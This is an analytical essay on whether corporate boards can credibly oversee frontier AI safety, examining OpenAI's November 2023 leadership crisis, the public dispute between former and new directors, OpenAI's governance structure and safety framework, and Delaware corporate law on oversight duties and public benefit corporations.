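# Whether corporate boards can oversee frontier AI safety after the OpenAI crisis

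## Background: what a board does and what happened at OpenAI

A company's board of directors appoints and supervises the chief executive, and can dismiss them. At companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the directors are the last people inside the company who can overrule its managers on safety. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later OpenAI announced his return. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued that self-governance, in which a company's own structures control its conduct without binding outside rules, does not work for AI companies. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman came back, disagreed.

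### What a board does

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the state law covering OpenAI and most large American companies, requires a corporation's affairs to be run "by or under the direction of" its board. At any sizable company, this means that managers run the business day to day under a chief executive, and directors supervise them. Directors meet only occasionally, and many have another full-time job. Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board since before the crisis, is also chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Directors can act only as a group, so a single worried director can ask questions, argue or resign, but cannot give engineers orders. Unless a company's own rules differ, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides.

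Some directors are also managers, most often the chief executive. The rest are non-executive directors, and those with no significant tie to the company, its managers or its large shareholders count as independent. American companies have a single board for managers and supervisors, while Germany and some other countries put them on two separate boards.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes principles of corporate governance that describe what a board is for. A board's most direct power is to choose the chief executive and, when necessary, replace them. The OECD also counts succession planning among the board's jobs, because a board that may have to replace the chief executive needs a successor in mind. Directors also review strategy, annual budgets and major spending, which at an AI company would include the largest contracts for computing power.

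Much of the rest of a board's work is asking questions, but non-executive directors usually have less access to information than the managers they supervise, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. The OECD's remedies are direct access to people such as the internal auditor or the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers and employees report to them. This protection is sensible because directors could not do their job without relying on such reports, but it also allows them to lawfully take a manager's word for a great deal.

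Finally, a board can delegate work to a committee of a few directors, such as an audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. In Delaware, a committee can exercise nearly all the powers of the full board, though it cannot, for instance, change the bylaws. The OECD holds that the whole board remains responsible for what its committees do, unless the law provides otherwise.

### What there is to oversee at an AI company

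Most boards worry about fraud, lawsuits and stolen data. Directors of a frontier AI company also worry that their product could help someone kill many people, or could do serious damage without anyone instructing it to.

Companies test for this danger by having staff try to draw out the most a model can do in a hazardous field. They may test, for example, whether it can help someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. A company's safety framework sets out in advance which test results call for which precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

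Each field has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that could give a novice meaningful help with a known weapon is at the High level, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The Critical level is for dangers with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. At this level, safeguards must be in place during development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

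Directors at OpenAI see a question about test results only after managers have framed it, advised on it and answered it, which matters for any judgement of the board. Employees run the tests, and an internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Release is also no longer the only decision that matters. A company also decides whether to keep training a model and whether to let its own staff use it, and a model with strong hacking skills can do harm at either stage, as well as after release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards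 for success. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. One reason was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, follows a model through research, internal deployment and external deployment. A board that first hears of a model shortly before launch has missed most of these stages.

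### How OpenAI is put together

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people can do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary because its research needed more capital than a charity could raise. Investors, chiefly Microsoft, put money into the subsidiary, while the nonprofit's board kept control of both. Most of the directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's dismissal. In an ordinary company, holders of a majority of the shares can vote the directors out, but the nonprofit had no shareholders. Its bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting.

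OpenAI's *Our structure* outlines the present arrangement, which dates from 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

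The Foundation's control therefore comes from special voting and governance rights, not the size of its stake. These rights let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had criticised the restructuring, adds that only the Foundation can appoint those directors, but others can also remove them. The coalition also notes that the Foundation can approve or reject safety and security decisions and block a model's release.

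In practice, the two boards have largely the same members. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the eight Foundation directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI.

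OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, before the Foundation took its new name, with Altman as a member. That September, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made it an independent committee led by Kolter, without Altman. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could, along with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. By September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had also appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and is likewise a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

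### The November 2023 crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI had six directors: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner from outside the company. That day the board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair; he resigned from the company within hours. Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return, then decided against it. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) recounts that on Monday 20 November OpenAI announced a different interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly of the video-streaming company Twitch. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless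 the board resigned. Meanwhile, Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research team of their own. Late on Tuesday 21 November, under pressure from employees and investors, the board agreed to take Altman back.

Altman formally resumed the post on 29 November (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor became chair, with Summers and D'Angelo as the other members, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Taylor promised an independent review in their messages to staff (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*), and on 8 December a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product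 safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board, which also gained three new directors.

On that account, the directors were not trying to block a dangerous model. The crisis still bears on safety because their stated complaint was that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, and because they responded by removing him, the strongest action a board can take.

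### Six checks

Oversight is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe it would find and stop a serious safety problem. Six questions help assess whether a board's oversight meets that standard.

1. Whom do the directors serve? A director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the body served, and a charity and a company with investors can want different things.
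2. What are they told? Test results, incidents and disagreements among staff have to reach the board, including the ones that managers would rather keep to themselves.
3. Can they judge what they are told? That takes time, technical knowledge and some staff of their own. One recruiter of directors told MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, that the board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo needed people who really understood what was happening in AI.
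4. Can they stop a release? The question is whether an order to stop would hold once employees, investors and customers pushed back, whatever the bylaws provide.
5. What can outsiders verify? A company's assurance that its board is watching is worth little if nobody else can look.
6. What can only the law add? A company can rewrite rules that it wrote for itself, and its rules do not bind its competitors.

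A board has to meet all four conditions, because strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. Suppose OpenAI's testers find something alarming in a new model. Before the board can keep that model from the public, the finding has to reach the directors, they have to understand it, they have to care more about it than about the launch, and their order has to hold. If any one of these fails, the model goes out, even if the other three work perfectly. If each worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the board would stop the model only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Those numbers are invented, and real failures tend to occur together, since a chief executive who can keep bad news from the board may also be able to outlast the directors.

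The 2023 board had uneven results on these checks. It looked strong on the first because most of its members were independent and held no equity, and the nonprofit they governed existed to serve its mission. It was, by its own statement, in trouble on the second. It looked weak on the fourth because its most important decision lasted five days.

Outside verification and law still matter even if all four steps work. The public would have no grounds to believe the steps work unless someone with no stake in the company could check, and a board that passes every other check today can lose its best directors or change its framework next year. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Some law already exists, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier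 AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

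## The claim to be judged: the exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley argued against self-governance in The Economist on 26 May 2024, six months after they left OpenAI's board. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May. The two pairs disagreed about Altman, his dismissal and whether OpenAI had shown that it could govern itself, but both said they wanted governments to regulate AI.

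### Toner and McCauley's argument

Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, wrote as former believers. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, and both had hoped that OpenAI's unusual structure would become a model for other companies. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If self-governance could work at any AI company, it would have worked at OpenAI, which put a nonprofit with a public mission in charge of the business.
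2. It did not work at OpenAI.
3. It failed because of the pressure to make money, and a company's own rules cannot reliably hold out against that pressure.
4. Therefore the public cannot leave AI companies to govern themselves, and governments must start building effective regulation now.

Most of their evidence for the second premise concerns Altman. DiBenedetto's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency* quotes their charge that his "long-standing patterns of behavior" had weakened the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. They wrote that several senior leaders had privately told the board that he cultivated "a toxic culture of lying" and behaved in ways one could call psychological abuse.

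They also pointed out that, since the crisis, Altman had returned to the board and senior safety staff had been leaving. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on the long-term risks of AI, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The former board members' position on regulation was more qualified than their headline suggested. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that they conceded bad laws could burden small companies and hold back competition. They wanted policymakers to write the rules independently of the leading AI companies and to watch for "moats", meaning rules that shield established firms from newcomers. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it supervises. Toner's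 own proposals that spring were fairly modest. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, she proposed audits of the leading companies and reports of AI incidents like those that follow plane crashes.

### Toner's examples

Toner described specific incidents two days later, in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). By her account:

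- The directors learned on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022.
- Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund, and did not tell them, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- More than once, he gave them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes that OpenAI had, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.
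- In October 2023, after Toner had co-written a research paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to its rival Anthropic, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

She said Altman had an innocent explanation for each incident, but the four directors who dismissed him lost faith in him because the incidents continued. That October, two executives told the board that they did not trust him either, and sent supporting screenshots. Altman answered that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

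The most careful outside check on these claims is a blog post, *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*. Its author accepts the ChatGPT story but doubts that it shows misconduct, because almost nobody at OpenAI expected the launch to matter. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI says it used Altman's name for the Startup Fund because that was the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no personal stake in the fund. The author found no public statement in which Altman denied any financial interest in OpenAI, only statements that he held no equity.

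The charge about Toner's seat is better supported. The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman had told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". Toner made one error when she said that the start-up investor Y Combinator had fired Altman from his previous job. Its co-founder Paul Graham had already disputed the word "fired" in December 2023, and after the interview he explained that Y Combinator had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

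The third incident on Toner's list matters most for safety oversight, and it has the least public detail. Toner did not say which processes Altman had misdescribed, or how. Sworn testimony in 2026 added to the record of Altman's dealings with the board.

### Taylor and Summers's reply

Taylor and Summers did not go through these incidents one by one. Their reply can also stand as a numbered argument, though the last step is more implied than stated:

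1. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, examined the dismissal at length, and Toner and McCauley both contributed to its review.
2. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners.
3. In six months of almost daily contact with the company, the new directors had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and on good terms with his managers.
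4. OpenAI had just formed a safety and security committee, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and supported effective regulation.
5. So readers should reject the former directors' account, and should not treat events at OpenAI as proof that a company like it cannot govern itself.

They also responded to the complaint about ChatGPT. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quotes their explanation that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a fair defence of Altman's good faith, but a weaker one of letting managers choose what to report to the board. If managers report only what they expect to be important, the directors will miss whatever the managers misjudge, which at OpenAI included the most consequential product launch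 in its history.

The two sides sound alike on regulation. Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reported for Reuters that the new board agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation. But "effective" can mean many things, and Altman had also said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, Taylor and Summers cited Altman's seat on an AI safety advisory board at the US Department of Homeland Security. That board had 22 members, including the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet. Taylor and Summers offered the seat as a sign of good citizenship, but Toner and McCauley had just warned against letting leading AI companies help shape the rules.

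### What WilmerHale did and found

Taylor and Summers rested most of their case on the WilmerHale review. They were the special committee in charge of it. They interviewed several law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as Taylor announced in December 2023. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI executives, and read more than 30,000 documents. They examined the management and governance problems people had raised with the old board, and others they found themselves.

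The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 partly supports each side. WilmerHale found a "breakdown in trust" and concluded that the board's statement of 17 November about Altman's candour accurately gave the directors' decision and reasons. It also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Taylor told reporters on a call that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024).

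WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors removed Altman. It found that they had rushed, given no warning to the people and companies that mattered most, made no full inquiry, and not let him answer their concerns.

Taken literally, WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him, though people have read a lot into it. The summary leaves open whether dismissing him was reasonable and whether he had in fact misled anyone. Saying that the November statement accurately gave the directors' reasons means that they were not hiding some other motive, but they could have been sincere and mistaken. The blog post on Toner's interview describes leaving these questions open as ordinary, since law firms usually report facts and legal conclusions and leave the verdict to the client.

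The clients here were Taylor and Summers, who were in an awkward position because they had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. In their letter threatening to resign, OpenAI's employees had also named Taylor as the sort of director they wanted. But the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked both men to serve. Taylor also said the March 2024 decision to keep Altman was unanimous. This may be the strongest evidence for Altman's defenders, because it would mean that D'Angelo agreed, and he had voted to dismiss Altman four months earlier and knew the case against him first-hand.

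Toner and McCauley complained in their article that OpenAI had given few specifics and had not released WilmerHale's report to employees, the press or the public. That complaint turned out to be too mild. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found, according to Tech Brew, that WilmerHale's inquiry had never produced a written report.

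The usual defence of the review does not quite answer this. In 2024 the blog post's author argued that companies seldom publish internal investigations, that OpenAI's summary was about as detailed as most, and that at least five directors had presumably read the report and still wanted Altman in charge. The first two points stand, but the third assumed that there was a written report. OpenAI's summary says that WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times, which fits a review delivered orally. Companies sometimes prefer that because a written report can surface in a lawsuit, so its absence does not make the inquiry a sham. But it leaves the public summary, which OpenAI issued itself, as the main record of what WilmerHale concluded. A director who joined later and wanted to know what the lawyers had found about Altman would have to ask the people who were briefed.

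Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). His resignation had nothing to do with AI and does not bear on the quality of the reply, but it left Taylor as the only member of the two-person committee still on the board.

### Did the reply answer the charge?

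The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers had attacked a straw man. The old board had said that Altman was not candid, not that an immediate safety problem had forced it to act. Taylor and Summers quoted WilmerHale on safety but left out the "breakdown in trust" and never used the word "candor". Marcus was particularly alarmed that they seemed to see no link between candor and safety, since directors who cannot trust the chief executive cannot judge whether the company is safe.

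The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about Taylor's response to the podcast, which repeated WilmerHale's list of things that had not caused the dismissal and added that more than 95% of employees had wanted Altman back. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of this contradicted what Toner had said, and he thought the statement came close to confirming her account. He has not softened since, and in *OpenAI #16* he answered no to the question in a New Yorker headline of whether Altman can be trusted.

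There is still a decent case for the reply. Toner and McCauley had brought up safety procedures and the departure of safety staff, and many readers had assumed since November 2023 that the board was trying to stop something dangerous, so it was worth correcting that assumption. Taylor and Summers had also heard far more evidence than any of their critics, and they put their reputations behind Altman. Toner and McCauley have not published the screenshots or the notes that directors compared in 2023, so outsiders have to take much of their account on trust too.

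"Highly forthcoming" does address candour, but it proves little. It describes Altman's behaviour towards a different board in a later period, when he had just lost his job over this complaint and had good reason to be open. Directors are also poor witnesses on this point, because they do not know what they have not been told. The old board had suspicions for years, on Toner's account, but acted only after two executives came forward.

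The reply mostly answers the charge about safety and leaves the charge about candour neither proved nor refuted. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with Toner's worst allegation, because a board can lose confidence in what it is told about safety processes without having a specific worry about a product.

### A bad structure or a badly handled dismissal?

The second premise in Toner and McCauley's argument is that OpenAI's structure failed. An obvious alternative is that the structure was fine and the directors bungled the job. WilmerHale's criticisms point that way, as does the employees' letter, whose signatories said they had repeatedly asked for specifics and never received any written evidence. A commentary from the business school IMD found "desperate amateurishness" in the whole affair. Mowshowitz, who broadly sides with the old board, also faults it for never explaining itself properly,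 and sees a contradiction in its members standing by a dismissal they then agreed to reverse.

Toner argues that the directors had little choice. They expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything, so they told almost no one except their lawyers. Once the news broke, she says, staff heard that either Altman would return at once with a new board of his choosing or the company would collapse. Some employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares. Others loved their teams or feared for their jobs, and some were afraid of Altman. Former employees might have backed the directors, but OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, on pain of losing their equity.

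It is hard to say whether a better-prepared dismissal would have held. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), and its chief executive openly backed Altman, so even a board with excellent documentation would have faced strong opposition. The bylaws worked as intended, since the directors had the power to dismiss Altman and used it within their discretion. The decision was undone because employees and an investor could walk away with most of what made the company valuable. According to the blog post, this is normal, since any board that wants to remove a chief executive has to persuade the people who could wreck the company by leaving. That is true, but if a safety decision can stand only when employees and investors agree with it, the nonprofit had less control than it appeared to have.

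The third premise, about profit, explains only part of what happened. Money is a good explanation for why the dismissal was reversed, but a poor one for why the directors stopped believing Altman, who held no equity in OpenAI. A chief executive can withhold information from directors out of ambition or impatience, or because he thinks they will get in the way, and the head of a charity with no investors could do the same. Toner and McCauley conflated two failures, the board's lack of reliable information and its inability to enforce its decision. Reducing the pressure to make a profit would help with the second but might do little for the first.

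### From one company to the rest

Even if OpenAI's structure did fail, OpenAI is only one company. Toner and McCauley rely on their first premise to generalize from it to other companies. When something fails under the best conditions anyone has tried, there is less reason to expect it to succeed under worse ones. This form of argument is sound, and their wording helps them, because they say that self-governance cannot *reliably* withstand profit incentives. A single failure is better evidence for that than for the claim that self-governance never can, which it would support only weakly.

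How much better depends on whether the directors mishandled the dismissal, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that a board's decision survives 95% of serious clashes with a chief executive under a reliable structure, and half of them under an unreliable one. A reversal like the one in 2023 is then ten times as likely under the unreliable structure (50% against 5%), so this single case is strong evidence that the structure was unreliable. Now suppose that the directors' own mistakes gave the dismissal a 50% chance of collapsing under any structure. The probability of a reversal becomes 75% under the unreliable structure and 52.5% under the reliable one. The ratio drops from 10 to about 1.4, so the case is only weak evidence of which structure the board had.

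It is also debatable whether OpenAI was the best case that Toner and McCauley took it to be. Its charter was about as good as anyone could ask for, but the events of November 2023 depended mostly on circumstances outside the charter, and these were unfavourable. The company relied heavily on one investor, its staff had a great deal of money tied up in its shares, and the nonprofit had no shareholders or members of its own who might have supported the directors. A company with a less noble charter and a better-prepared board might do better.

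Toner and McCauley's final step, from failed self-governance to government regulation, also requires the premise that regulators would do better. *We need to democratize AI*, an essay on the philosophy site IAI, also treats the crisis as a failure of accountability, but it calls state regulation sluggish and presents a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests as more promising. Toner and McCauley's own warnings about loopholes and capture suggest that they knew regulation could fail too. To complete their argument, they would have had to show that an outside regulator could get the information that OpenAI's directors say they were denied, and could make an unpopular decision last longer than the board's, which was reversed after five days.

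## First check: whose interests the directors must serve

Toner and McCauley blamed the pressure to make money, so the first check is what the law requires of directors where money is concerned. An outsider can usually find out whom the directors must serve, who can sue them if they fail, and who chooses them. The answers depend on the company's legal form, and OpenAI combines the second and third forms below.

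| Legal form | Whose interests directors must serve | Who can sue them for failing | Who usually chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders, the people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit, in balance | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders |
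| Nonprofit | Its charitable mission | Mainly the state attorney general | Often the existing directors |

### The ordinary company

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that they can look after customers, staff or the public only as a means to that end. In practice, directors still have a lot of discretion over safety. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that they were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company, and a shareholder who objects must first overcome that presumption. A court would therefore probably let the board of an ordinary AI company delay a model for a year on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the business, or release it on the grounds that a delay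 would lose the market to a rival.

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but sometimes directors make no decision because they never hear about the problem. The Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case, covers this situation. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and then monitor it. They breach the duty if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the one they have. A shareholder who sues must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Delaware judges have called a Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case.

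A shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries, a large Texas ice cream maker, overcame the first hurdle. In 2015 Blue Bell recalled all its products after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, killed three people. The case was still at an early stage, so the judges had to take the facts from the shareholder's complaint. According to the complaint, managers had seen warnings for years. Inspectors found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons in 2009, and in 2014 the company had ten positive tests for listeria. None of this reached the board, although a manager told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on 19 February 2015 without discussing listeria, and Blue Bell began its first recall four days later.

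A lower court dismissed the claim, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and the shareholder was really complaining that they had worked badly. Leo Strine, then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). He pointed out that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors argued that regulators inspected the plants and that managers kept the board informed about operations. Strine held that neither was a system for telling the board about the company's most important safety risk, and that the directors had to at least "try" to set one up.

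*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. The model had new software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was pointing too high, and in both crashes the software forced the plane down. Two public pension funds that held Boeing shares sued over the directors' oversight. By their account, none of the board's five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety. When the board approved the plane's development in 2011, no director asked whether fitting larger engines would make it less safe. Employees' safety concerns went to a Safety Review Board, a group of middle managers with no link to the directors.

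The directors were slow to act even after the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to them, and his half-page email left out the software. Their first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 they decided to postpone their own investigation, and the second plane crashed weeks later. Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the claim against the directors go ahead on both Caremark grounds. She found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no reporting system for safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash.

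The directors settled the case in November 2021 for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, as Carrier Management (2021) reported. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) put the cost of the crashes to Boeing at more than $20 billion, so the settlement equaled just over 1% of that cost. Boeing also agreed to have separate people as chair and chief executive, publish annual safety reports, and create an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work for the aviation regulator. FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* adds that Boeing had to find a director with aviation or safety experience. These reforms were probably worth more to people who fly than the money was.

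### What the Caremark duty leaves out

Strine said explicitly that he was not judging how well a board's reporting system worked. Delaware judges have dismissed Caremark claims against a bank that paid $50 million in fines, against General Motors after its conduct led to customers' deaths, and against Citigroup after it lost billions on subprime mortgages. In each case the board had some system for monitoring risk. This leniency makes sense because after any disaster someone can find a warning that the directors might have noticed, and few sensible people would join a board if every such warning could cost them their savings.

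But it requires little of a frontier AI company's board. OpenAI has a safety committee, a written safety framework and briefings on major models, so its board would almost certainly pass the test that Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards appeared to fail, even if the briefings were poor. A shareholder would then have to show that the directors knew about a specific danger and deliberately did nothing. Strine and Zurn also relied on food and aviation being regulated industries. A shareholder would have a weaker case against an AI company if its model did great harm but the company broke no law, though directors now have frontier AI laws to comply with in California and the European Union.

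The larger problem is that injured people cannot enforce the duty, because directors owe it to the company. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but they must first show that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue, typically because most of the directors might be liable themselves. Someone who falls ill from contaminated ice cream can sue the manufacturer, but normally has no Caremark claim against its directors. Zurn acknowledged how callous this might seem. She called the dead and their families the "primary victims" of the crashes, and said corporate law recognises "another set of victims", Boeing and its shareholders. If an AI model helped someone kill thousands of people outside the company, a Caremark case would concern the company's financial losses.

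### When shareholders would take the risk

Disasters cost shareholders money too, so their interests often match the public's. These interests diverge when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model, and that the release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $2 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $5 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain. The expected loss to the world is $20 billion. Directors who agreed on all these facts would therefore release the model if they served the shareholders and hold it back if they served the public.

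Some evidence from banking suggests that loyalty to shareholders does not make a company prudent. In *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012), the economists Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared large banks in many countries to see which characteristics before the financial crisis were linked to share returns during the worst of it, from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if poor governance had caused the losses. The banks with the highest returns in 2006 also tended to do badly. A plausible explanation is that the shareholder-friendly boards took risks that looked profitable before the crisis because their shareholders wanted them to.

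This comparison applies only partly to AI. Beltratti and Stulz measured losses to shareholders, not harm to the public, and a correlation across banks does not prove that the boards caused the losses. Banks also borrow unusually heavily and can hope for a government rescue. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that a board that does well on standard governance measures will also be careful. Boards tend to score better on those measures when they are independent of managers. That independence would have been useful at OpenAI in 2023, but a board can have it and still want everything its investors want.

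### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a PBC.

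The duty to balance is weak because few people can enforce it. The same statute says that directors have no duty to the outsiders whose interests they are supposed to weigh, so someone harmed by a PBC cannot sue its directors for getting the balance wrong. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue, or $2 million worth if the company is listed on a national stock exchange. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the Foundation's stake of about 26% at $130 billion, which makes the whole company worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. A stock market listing would therefore let far more shareholders sue, but it would not let outsiders do so.

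The statute also gives directors a strong defence. It treats them as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, applied this protection to a deal that changed control of a PBC, in the first written decision on the subject. The company, MPower Financing, which lends to international students, was running out of cash. A committee of its directors approved a rescue that could raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders complained that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

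Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook ruled that directors of a PBC do not have this obligation, since they have other interests to weigh, and he dismissed the case. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) points out that MPower won because the shareholders had never alleged that the directors failed to balance the different interests. The directors did not have to show that they had balanced them.

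The ruling would give an AI company's directors strong protection from shareholder lawsuits if they turned down a profitable release or a takeover offer for the sake of safety. It also means that directors who went ahead could not claim that the law had forced them to. But directors who considered safety, recorded that in the minutes and still went ahead for the money would have much the same protection.

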